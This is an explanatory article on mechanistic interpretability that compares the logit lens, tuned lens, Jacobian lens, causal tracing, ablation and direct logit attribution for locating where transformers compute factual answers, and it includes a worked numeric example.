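# Locating where a transformer computes a factual answer: logit lens, causal tracing and ablation

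## What attention and feed-forward sublayers do when a model answers a factual question

Large language models can complete sentences that state facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model continues with "Seattle". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, want to know which parts of the model produced that word. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this prompt in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to trace how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Much later work has kept their terms and data.

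The models in this research are transformers that process text from left to right and predict what comes next. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). If each word counts as one token, the Space Needle prompt has six tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each layer has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, which many papers call the MLP.

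### Attention and feed-forward sublayers

An attention sublayer moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then averages the value vectors from those positions using those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies. At "downtown", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "Needle" and copy whatever the vector there encodes about location. A mask sets the weight on later positions to zero, so nothing that the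 model computes at "Space" can depend on "Needle".

A feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately and has no access to the others. It multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

m = W_out σ(W_in x)

Each number in the middle of a feed-forward sublayer is the activation of one neuron. The activation is high when the input matches a pattern set by the neuron's incoming weights. The neuron's outgoing weights form a fixed vector, which is multiplied by the activation and added to the output. Researchers often compare this to a key-value memory, with the pattern as the key and the vector as the value. On this view, neurons that respond to the Space Needle could add a vector that favours "Seattle", which is one reason to look for stored facts in these sublayers. Many recent models use a gated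 variant with a third matrix, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The gated variant also processes each position separately.

### The residual stream

Neither kind of sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model keeps one such stream for every token position. At a given position, layer l changes the stream as follows:

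h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention sublayer and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward sublayer. The starting value h(0) is the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position; most newer models supply that information inside the attention sublayers instead. The attention sublayer reads h(l−1) at this position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward sublayer then reads h(l−1) + a(l), although in some models, such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the two sublayers run in parallel and both read h(l−1). Each sublayer normalises its input but adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Researchers first wrote the equation for earlier models, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies it unchanged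 to GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

After the last layer, L, the model takes the stream at the final token of the prompt, normalises it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If u is the vector in the unembedding matrix that belongs to "Seattle", then

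logit(Seattle) = u · norm(h(L))

Because every layer only adds to the stream, h(L) is a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

In GPT-2 XL this sum has 97 terms, one for the embedding and 96 for the sublayers. The normalisation stands in the way of splitting the logit in the same manner, since it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. Researchers get round this by holding that number, s, at the value it took in the run under study and folding the remaining, linear steps of the normalisation into u. Apart from a constant, the logit then becomes

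logit(Seattle) = [u · h(0) + u · a(1) + u · m(1) + … + u · a(L) + u · m(L)] / s

Each sublayer now has its own number, positive if its output raised the score of "Seattle" and negative if it lowered the score. We can assign these numbers because each sublayer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing the vector with a new one.

The terms in this sum are not independent. The output of layer 30 depends on what layers 1 to 29 wrote, so a term from layer 30 may be large because of work done much earlier. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what other components have written. If so, a large term may only cancel another. The sum also covers only one position, so it has no term for what the feed-forward sublayers add to the stream at "Needle", which can affect the prediction only if an attention head carries it to "downtown".

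### Facts as prompts

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" gives the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. Papers on this topic repeatedly refer to two positions in the prompt. The last subject token is the final token of the entity's name, here "Needle". The answer position is the last token of the prompt, here "downtown", from which the model predicts the next word.

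The last subject token matters because of the one-way mask. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) observe in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that it is the only position within the name from which the model can read the whole name. At "Space", for example, the model cannot yet tell the Space Needle from the Space Shuttle. Meng and colleagues found exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive position was "Windows", which is enough to identify Microsoft as the maker, and the model's answer about the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" did not depend on "Electric".

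Most of the prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built from an earlier collection, ParaRel, whose subjects and objects are entities in the Wikidata database. ParaRel supplies hand-written templates for each relation, such as "{} plays the sport of", where {} stands for a subject like LeBron James. CounterFact gets its name from its original purpose, which was to test editing a model to assert a falsehood. Each record pairs the true object with a false one so that researchers can make such an edit and check what else changes, but studies that locate facts need only the true object.

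They also need prompts that the model answers correctly, since a wrong answer contains no recall to locate. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each template freely, kept the cases where it produced the correct object before any other capitalised word, and used the text up to that object as the prompt. In their sample of 1,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0%, so the correct answer to a "known" fact often has only a modest probability. Geva and colleagues used the same procedure to obtain 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Choe and colleagues used 100 correctly answered prompts per model.

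The measurements cover only one token, even when the answer is longer. Geva and colleagues accept a first fragment, such as "Wash" for "Washington", as the answer. The experiment does not examine how the model produces the rest of a long name, or the model's errors.

More seriously, the filter checks only whether an answer is right, not how the model arrived at it. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored Lindgren's birthplace, or because the name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, checked the 1,209 GPT-2 XL prompts for such shortcuts. They replaced subjects with "it" or "he" to see whether the rest of the prompt suggested the answer, and they asked the model in which country or city a given name is common. In 510 cases the answer might have come from a shortcut. Only about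 478 prompts showed no sign of one and also had a subject well known enough (over 1,000 Wikipedia page views in a year) for the model to have plausibly memorised the fact. Eight prompts contained the word "not" because GPT-2 XL had written part of the prompt itself. One reads "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", and the dataset counts "French" as correct.

These counts are rough. A model may know a fact and also be able to guess it, so a flagged prompt is not proof of a shortcut, and the filters miss some shortcuts. But the mixture affects results. Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts to elicit exact recall, heuristics and guesswork, and applied causal tracing to each. This method corrupts the subject with noise and restores clean states one place at a time. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer feed-forward sublayers at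 the last subject token. The peak remained when they pooled the sets, although two thirds of the prompts came from sets that do not show it on their own. An average over "known facts" can therefore describe a mechanism that the model does not use for many of the individual prompts.

### Four meanings of "where"

Even for a single prompt and model, "where is the answer computed?" is ambiguous. Suppose that, in a simplified version of the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 XL, a feed-forward sublayer in layer 17 adds the landmark's location to the stream at "Needle", and an attention head in layer 32 copies it to "downtown". Four reasonable methods could each give a different answer to the question.

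The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state to see which words that state would predict. At "downtown", it would show "Seattle" becoming the top prediction after layer 32. The information may still have been present earlier, either at another position or in a form that the unembedding does not decode.

Direct logit attribution computes each term of the sum above. It would assign a contribution to the attention sublayer in layer 32 but none to layer 17, because the output of layer 17 at "Needle" reaches the logit only through later components. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as a measure of a component's direct effect.

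Causal tracing tests which state is enough to restore the answer in a run with a corrupted subject. Restoring the clean residual stream at "Needle", somewhere between layers 17 and 32, would bring back "Seattle". However, a state can pass this test merely because the information flows through it. Restoring the last layer's state at the answer position, for example, always restores the prediction completely because the prediction is computed from that state, so the result doesn't show where the fact came from.

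Ablation removes a component and measures how much worse the model performs. If removing the head in layer 32 stops the model from answering "Seattle", the head was necessary. If the model still answers "Seattle", the head may have contributed nothing, or another head may have compensated for its absence. Geva and colleagues ablate connections instead of components, by blocking the answer position from attending to the subject. They stress that this tests where critical information propagates, not where it is located.

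These methods each test something different, so conflicting results need not mean that one experiment went wrong. Choe and colleagues found such a conflict in Qwen and DeepSeek models. Restoring the early attention outputs at the last subject token brought back much of the answer's probability, but holding early attention outputs at their corrupted values while restoring other states lowered that probability only slightly. They took this to mean that the second intervention was too weak, so they set the outputs to zero over five consecutive layers, which did reduce recall. Alternatively, those outputs may have been sufficient for the answer but not necessary.

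All four questions also concern activations, the values that pass through the network during a run, and a component whose activations matter need not hold the fact in its own weights. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that activation-based methods in general have this problem, because a module may look critical when it collects or amplifies signals from earlier ones. The paper proposes transplanting weights between two versions of a model instead, but tests this on instruction following, not on facts.

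### Layer, sublayer and position

A location inside a transformer has three coordinates: the layer, the type of sublayer and the token position. GPT-2 XL produces 576 sublayer outputs for the six-token Space Needle prompt. A claim that leaves out a coordinate can easily mislead. Meng and colleagues found feed-forward sublayers dominant at the last subject token and attention more important at the answer position, in later layers. "Feed-forward sublayers recall the fact" and "attention recalls the fact" can therefore seem to conflict when they leave out the layer and token position.

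Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models and papers. Layer 20 is below the middle of GPT-2 XL but close to the top of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and some papers count from zero while others count from one. A reported layer also usually stands for a range of layers. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single attention or feed-forward output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time and plotted each result near the middle of the range. Geva and colleagues blocked attention over nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. A peak at layer 17 in such a study is therefore evidence about a range of layers around 17, and it doesn't show how much each sublayer in that range contributes.

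## Decoding intermediate states into words

A lens is a method that turns an intermediate state into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens applies the model's output step directly to the state. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first multiply the state by a matrix that stands in for the remaining layers, and they get that matrix in different ways. The same state can give different words under different lenses, so a claim such as "the model has found 'Seattle' by layer 20" depends on the lens used.

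### The logit lens

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens in 2020. With W_U for the unembedding matrix, its formula is

logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h(l)))

The lens leaves out everything the later sublayers add, so it gives the prediction the model would make if those sublayers all produced zeros. After the last layer, it gives the model's actual prediction. The lens needs no training. Researchers can also apply it to the output of a single sublayer, which is the idea behind direct logit attribution.

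*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that nostalgebraist found GPT-2's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. Newer models can show a similar progression. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the lens to Gemma-3-4b, a Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top tokens are ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The prompt doesn't name the animal, so the model worked out "spider" on the way to its answer.

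The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the output layer's coordinates, so the direction that the unembedding decodes as "Seattle" must also stand for Seattle in layer 10. But the training loss depends only on the model's final prediction, so an early layer can store the city along any direction that a later sublayer can convert to the output coordinates. There is some reason to expect the coordinates to match in late layers, because whatever a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it, and few layers remain to change it.

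In some models the assumption fails for most of the network. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. This was true even when they used nostalgebraist's adaptation of the lens for GPT-Neo, which runs the model's last layer before decoding. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

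The lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the prompt. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once under the lens and once at the model's output. They compared the two averages using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was only 0.0068 bits. If the probability of "Seattle" rises between two layers, the cause may therefore be a change in the lens's bias, unrelated to the Space Needle.

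Belrose and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Later sublayers may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and the output step may rely on it. The model's representations also drift with depth, often changing sharply at the final layer. A few dimensions with very large values, which appear at some layers and not others, make the mismatch between layers worse.

### The tuned lens

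Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both problems. For each layer they train a square matrix A(l) and a vector b(l):

tuned lens = softmax(W_U norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

The vector b(l) replaces the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix A(l) converts from one layer's coordinates to those of the output. Training keeps the model frozen and starts from the logit lens, with A(l) set to the identity matrix. It then adjusts A(l) and b(l) over 250 steps to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final prediction on the same text. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the word that actually came next, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

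On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token much better. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output. Removing these directions from the model's states tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

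However, the matrix learns anything that helps predict the final output, including regularities in what later layers do. Suppose that, on a question about the capital of France, the state at layer 15 represents only "France" and "capital", and later layers turn these into "Paris". If this happens often in the training text, the lens can learn to decode the layer 15 state as "Paris". A researcher would then conclude that the model retrieved the answer earlier than it did. When the aim is to find the layer responsible for a fact, this error is worse than an unreadable result because the output doesn't look wrong.

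*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the tuned lens and the logit lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer to one prompt was "red", and the model had to identify Mars first to reach it. With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the tuned lens gave "red" as its top token from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in its list at some layers, but ranked lower. The logit lens was unreadable below layer 58, but above that it gave "Mars" and then "red".

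They also found that the trained matrices had almost no effect in the first third of the model. At those layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the bias b(l), which is the same for every input. A lens can therefore predict the output better without decoding more information from the state.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published an alternative in July 2026. Their method starts from the effect of a small change. If we slightly alter the state at "Needle" in layer 20, the change passes through the later layers and alters the final state at "Needle" and at every position after it. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the intermediate state. The Jacobian lens uses an average of these matrices:

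J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h(l)))

Here h(l, t) is the stream after layer l at position t. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and about 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. Each layer gets one matrix, which researchers can apply to any prompt. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues usually take the derivative of the next-to-last layer's state, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

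On a single prompt, the derivative mixes a concept's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over unrelated prompts keeps the general effect, so J(l) does not give the exact effect of a state on any particular prompt.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, explains why a derivative should be less prone than the tuned lens to skipping ahead. A matrix trained to predict the final state picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept by the end, including what later layers compute from it. A derivative measures what happens when the state contains a tiny amount more of the concept, which is too little to set off further nonlinear processing. The Jacobian lens could still skip ahead, because its derivative passes through the later layers. If these turned "France" into "Paris" by a nearly linear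 step on most prompts, the lens could show "Paris" early.

Because the average includes later positions, a top token under this lens need not be a prediction of the next word. The review illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". On the usual account of factual recall, feed-forward sublayers at "Jordan" add many of the facts the model has stored about him, including basketball and Chicago. "Basketball" is more likely to appear somewhere later in the text than right after "Jordan". If a lens gives "basketball" at "Jordan", this suggests that the information is available for attention heads to carry to later positions, though the model may never use it. Because of the one-way mask, the state at "Jordan" is the same whether the text continues with his sport or his childhood.

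According to the review, most of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from these later positions, and versions of the lens that use only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. Gurnee and colleagues treat the difference as less important and describe the results as fairly consistent across the versions they tried.

### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, like the spider in the question about legs. They applied each lens at one chosen position and checked how high the concept ranked at any layer.

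The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the chosen position was a full stop or a line break and the next token had little to do with the concept. The multi-step questions are the closest of the six sets to ordinary factual recall, and on them the logit lens trailed by less than the overall result suggests. None of the sets covers the recall of a single fact, because the concept to find would then be the answer itself.

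The ranking changes completely when lenses are tested on how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens did worst, and was less accurate than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, since they did not design it to anticipate the output. The choice of measure can therefore favour either the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens.

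Agreement between the lenses depends on depth. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, no two lenses agreed on the top token and none gave meaningful words. Between about layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. Between about layers 62 and 92, the logit lens increasingly agreed with the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens continued to give the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three gave the next token. *J-Space* shows the same difference on the Gemma prompt, where the Jacobian lens gives "spiders" at layer 21, at least five layers before the logit lens gives "spider".

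Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers are unreadable because of the model or because of the lens. These layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form that an average over so many later layers cannot capture. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the model retrieved a fact at the first layer where the fact becomes readable.

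### Replications on other models

The review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, Alibaba's open model. The reviewer and two collaborators fitted the lens on 25 passages and wrote new prompts to suit a weaker model. The multilingual and typo results replicated. Scores on associations were low, but the reviewer counts that result as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, and the reviewer thinks the cause may be either mistakes in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities.

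Besides reading concepts, the replication tested whether exchanging one for another changed the answer, and the result on multi-step factual questions was ambiguous. On a question that requires identifying France and then naming its capital, replacing the intermediate "France" changed the answer, but replacing "Paris" directly always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the directions for France and Paris are closely related in Qwen, so that changing one partly changes the other. If so, the experiment does not show that Qwen first identifies the country and then looks up its capital. In Claude's middle layers, however, exchanging the intermediate concept was significantly more effective than exchanging the answer, which this explanation would not account for.

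In an independent test on GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the model's own top token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a virtual tie at the other. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the token's typical rank under the Jacobian lens in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still ranked it higher at every layer of the small model.

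The GPT-2 results conflict with Anthropic's less than they appear to. The Jacobian lens also came last at predicting the next token in Claude, and the GPT-2 test did not look for intermediate concepts. The logit lens also works well on GPT-2. It is harder to explain why, at layer 9, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, since it averages over later positions and should have had an advantage there. In the larger model, the gap mostly grew with distance. The method may work only in larger models, but the evidence so far comes from too few of them to tell.

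### Agreement with Patchscopes

Patchscopes, a 2024 method, decodes a state by copying it into a second run of the model, where a prompt leads the model to put the state into words. The output can be a phrase rather than just a list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods need more compute and are more likely to produce text that has no basis in the state.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured how often these decoders agree. They used the logit lens at each step of a model's written reasoning to find when the model reaches its answer, checking whether the state already decoded to the correct one. When they repeated the check with Patchscopes, it agreed with the logit lens on 75.6% of steps in the middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer, over 8,864 steps from three models. A tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least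 99.2% of steps in each of four combinations of model and benchmark.

When the logit lens and Patchscopes disagreed, Patchscopes was nearly always the one that found the answer. The opposite happened on none of the steps in the middle layers and on 1.5% at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, so researchers can usually trust it when it finds an answer. But Patchscopes runs the state through further layers, which could compute an answer that the original state did not yet contain. The disagreement at the final layer supports this concern, because the logit lens there matches the model's actual next token more than 99% of the time and so cannot be missing much of what the model is about to output.

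These rates do not measure how accurate a lens is on factual recall. Li and colleagues compared yes-or-no judgements about one answer, and two decoders that both output "no" on most steps will agree on most steps. Their benchmarks also consist of mathematics, logic and other reasoning problems. The 99.2% agreement is compatible with the poor match Gurnee and colleagues found between the tuned lens and the logit lens, because two lenses can both show that "Seattle" is not yet likely and still give different top tokens.

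### Concepts without a token of their own

All three lenses score single tokens, but many names and concepts span several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up under the Jacobian lens only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 multi-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens recovered single-token concepts well but did sharply worse as concepts got longer.

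They also built a lens for whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear, then used the model's average state at that point to derive a vector for the word. With these vectors, recovery stayed roughly constant regardless of the concept's length. The vectors could also be used to change the model's answers. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not. However, like the tuned lens, the new lens sometimes produced the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

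A single token can also have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that "bug" has one row in the unembedding matrix, whether the text is about insects or software. If a lens gives "bug", we cannot tell from the word alone which meaning the state represents. The same applies to names shared by a person and a place.

### The effect of the fitting text

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens depend on the text used to fit them. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses on English and on Chinese text and applied them to the same intermediate states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the city's Chinese name. In Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 64–100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted on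 different samples of the same language differed on only 1–10%. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts in Qwen3.5-9B.

Gurnee et al. found English tokens at intermediate layers on a Chinese prompt and took this as evidence that the model was computing in English. He et al. show that the language of the tokens can come from the lens instead. On 39 of 80 prompts in Qwen3.5-9B, the most frequent script across the layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens.

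The concept a lens decodes is often more stable than the word. He and colleagues broke down the unembedding vectors into shared features, so that "London" and 伦敦 can have a feature in common. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores on 75%. At layer 21, the earliest they tested, the lenses had the same top feature on only 26% of prompts. The text used for fitting therefore matters most in the earlier layers, where researchers also most need an alternative to the logit lens.

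### States that affect the answer but do not decode

A state can contain what the model needs for an answer without decoding to that answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which represent a task such as "name the capital of this country". Each vector is the average state at the end of prompts with 15 worked examples, minus the average state for prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the state at one layer can make the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt.

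The largest gap between steering and decoding on a factual task came from country capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave an accuracy of up to 88.0%. Without the vector, the logit lens placed the correct capital among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer. The vectors decoded to unrelated tokens, even on tasks where they worked more than 90% of the time. Nadaf argues that they encode an instruction for later layers rather than an answer. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded even though the logit lens could decode almost nothing.

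The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but scored the lens only on the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's next-token prediction. Yet even with the vector added, the correct capital was in the lens's top ten for at most 7.8% of countries. The steered model may often have written something else before the capital. If so, the lens's low score does not show that the information was hidden.

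Nadaf also tried stronger decoders. A simplified tuned lens, which can rescale and shift each dimension but not mix them, closed only one of 14 gaps in a separate count. A small neural network trained to read the answers recovered five of the ten cases, including country capitals in Llama. It found the capitals most easily at layer 2, long before any lens could. In those cases the answer was present in a form that the unembedding does not decode. However, a trained network may also compute an answer from a state that only identifies the country, so its success does not prove that the model had already retrieved the capital.

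### Differences between models

The layer at which an answer becomes readable varies from model to model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa, a method that tries to make models more truthful by comparing the logit lens's predictions at an early layer with the final ones. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the first Llama model's accuracy from 26% to 32% and Pythia's from 23% to 26%. None of the other eight models improved, and three got worse.

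Da Silva and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers. Within each model, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, though that layer differed between models. The rise may therefore show when a model starts to assign more probability to possible answers, whether or not they are true. Researchers who track only the correct answer could easily mistake this for retrieval of the fact. Tracking a plausible wrong answer as well helps to distinguish the two.

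### From readable to used

Even when a lens correctly decodes a concept, the model may not use it. The usual test is to change the concept and see whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly the state points along the lens's directions for two tokens, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8, so the model must have used something along those directions to answer.

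Swapping one concept for another in a model's intermediate states does not always change its answer. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. It did in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. *J-Space* reports 76 successes in 192 trials overall, and 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. In the failed trials, the model usually gave its original answer. Often the original concept had not been strongly active along its direction, which suggests that the model was representing it in some other way.

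The same readable concept can matter for one task and not for another. In *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to continue the text or name an author who wrote in that language. When they replaced the "Spanish" concept with "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez but still continued the passage in Spanish. If they had tested only the continuation, they would have concluded that the concept had no function.

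Models can also use information that a lens does not show. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, although "past" never appeared among the Jacobian lens's top tokens. The word did appear when they asked about the tense directly. They also built a detector from the average difference between past-tense and present-tense sentences, and it responded strongly to the past tense even when "past" was far down the lens's list. So the absence of "Seattle" from a lens's output is weak evidence that the model has not yet identified the city.

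Testing the final answer is harder than testing an intermediate concept. Li and colleagues removed the answer's unembedding direction from the state at one layer and let the model continue. Between 0% and 55% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, depending on the model, benchmark and layer. They tried several removal strengths and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. At high strengths, the text sometimes broke down into fragments of words. Even a clean removal would be hard to interpret, because the state itself is part of the final sum. Removing the direction of "Seattle" at the answer position therefore lowers that word's logit even if no later sublayer used it.

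## Measuring what each sublayer adds to the answer's score

While a lens decodes a whole state, direct logit attribution calculates how much each sublayer's output adds to the answer's logit. It needs only one run of the model and no training.

### The formula

In GPT-2, the normalisation before the unembedding has the form

norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / s(x) + β

Here s(x) is the standard deviation of the numbers in x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Many newer models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

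With s held at its value in the run under study, and the other, linear steps folded into the answer's unembedding vector u, a sublayer with output c contributes

contribution(c) = u · c / s

In an example from He and colleagues, the contributions summed to within 0.04 of an exact difference of 4.31 logits. The algebra guarantees this agreement, so the agreement does not show that any single term is a good measure of what a sublayer did.

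A logit also means little on its own, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often measure what each sublayer adds to the difference between two tokens' logits, replacing u with the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use the example "A report about the Impressionists", after which GPT-2 small assigns a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have". The logit difference is 3.1, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

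### A worked example

A toy model uses RMSNorm and has only two numbers in its residual stream. Its unembedding vectors are (3, 1) for "Seattle" and (1, 2) for "Portland". Three sublayers write at "downtown", and the attention sublayer in layer 2 erases half of what the attention sublayer in layer 1 wrote. Their outputs add up to (7, 1), whose root mean square is 5, so each contribution is a dot product divided by 5.

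| Source | Output | "Seattle" | "Portland" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 1 | (4, 0) | +2.4 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | (4, −1) | +2.2 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Attention, layer 2 | (−2, 0) | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The model assigns "Seattle" about 13 times the probability of "Portland", and the feed-forward sublayer contributes most to that difference. The embedding raises both logits by 1.0, so it doesn't affect their relative probability, but attribution to the "Seattle" logit alone would count it as a contribution. It would also miss a sublayer that helps "Seattle" only by lowering the "Portland" logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a related method that attributes single logits, and lists its failure to capture suppression as a limitation.

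A limitation of the logit difference is that it depends on which wrong answer is chosen. A sublayer that raises the logits of all city names equally contributes nothing to "Seattle" minus "Portland", but could contribute a lot to "Seattle" minus "the".

### Heads, source positions and neurons

An attention sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads. The sublayer's term therefore splits into one number for each pair of head and source position. *Summing Up the Facts* uses this split to measure how much each group of prompt tokens contributes directly to the answer, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to compare two parts of a prompt.

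By the middle layers, however, the stream at "Needle" also contains information from "Space", so a position's contribution can't all be credited to the word at that position. Ferrando and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much of each intermediate state comes from each input token. In their illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so it is credited with 5 + 1 = 6 logits. On grammar tests, the correction helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

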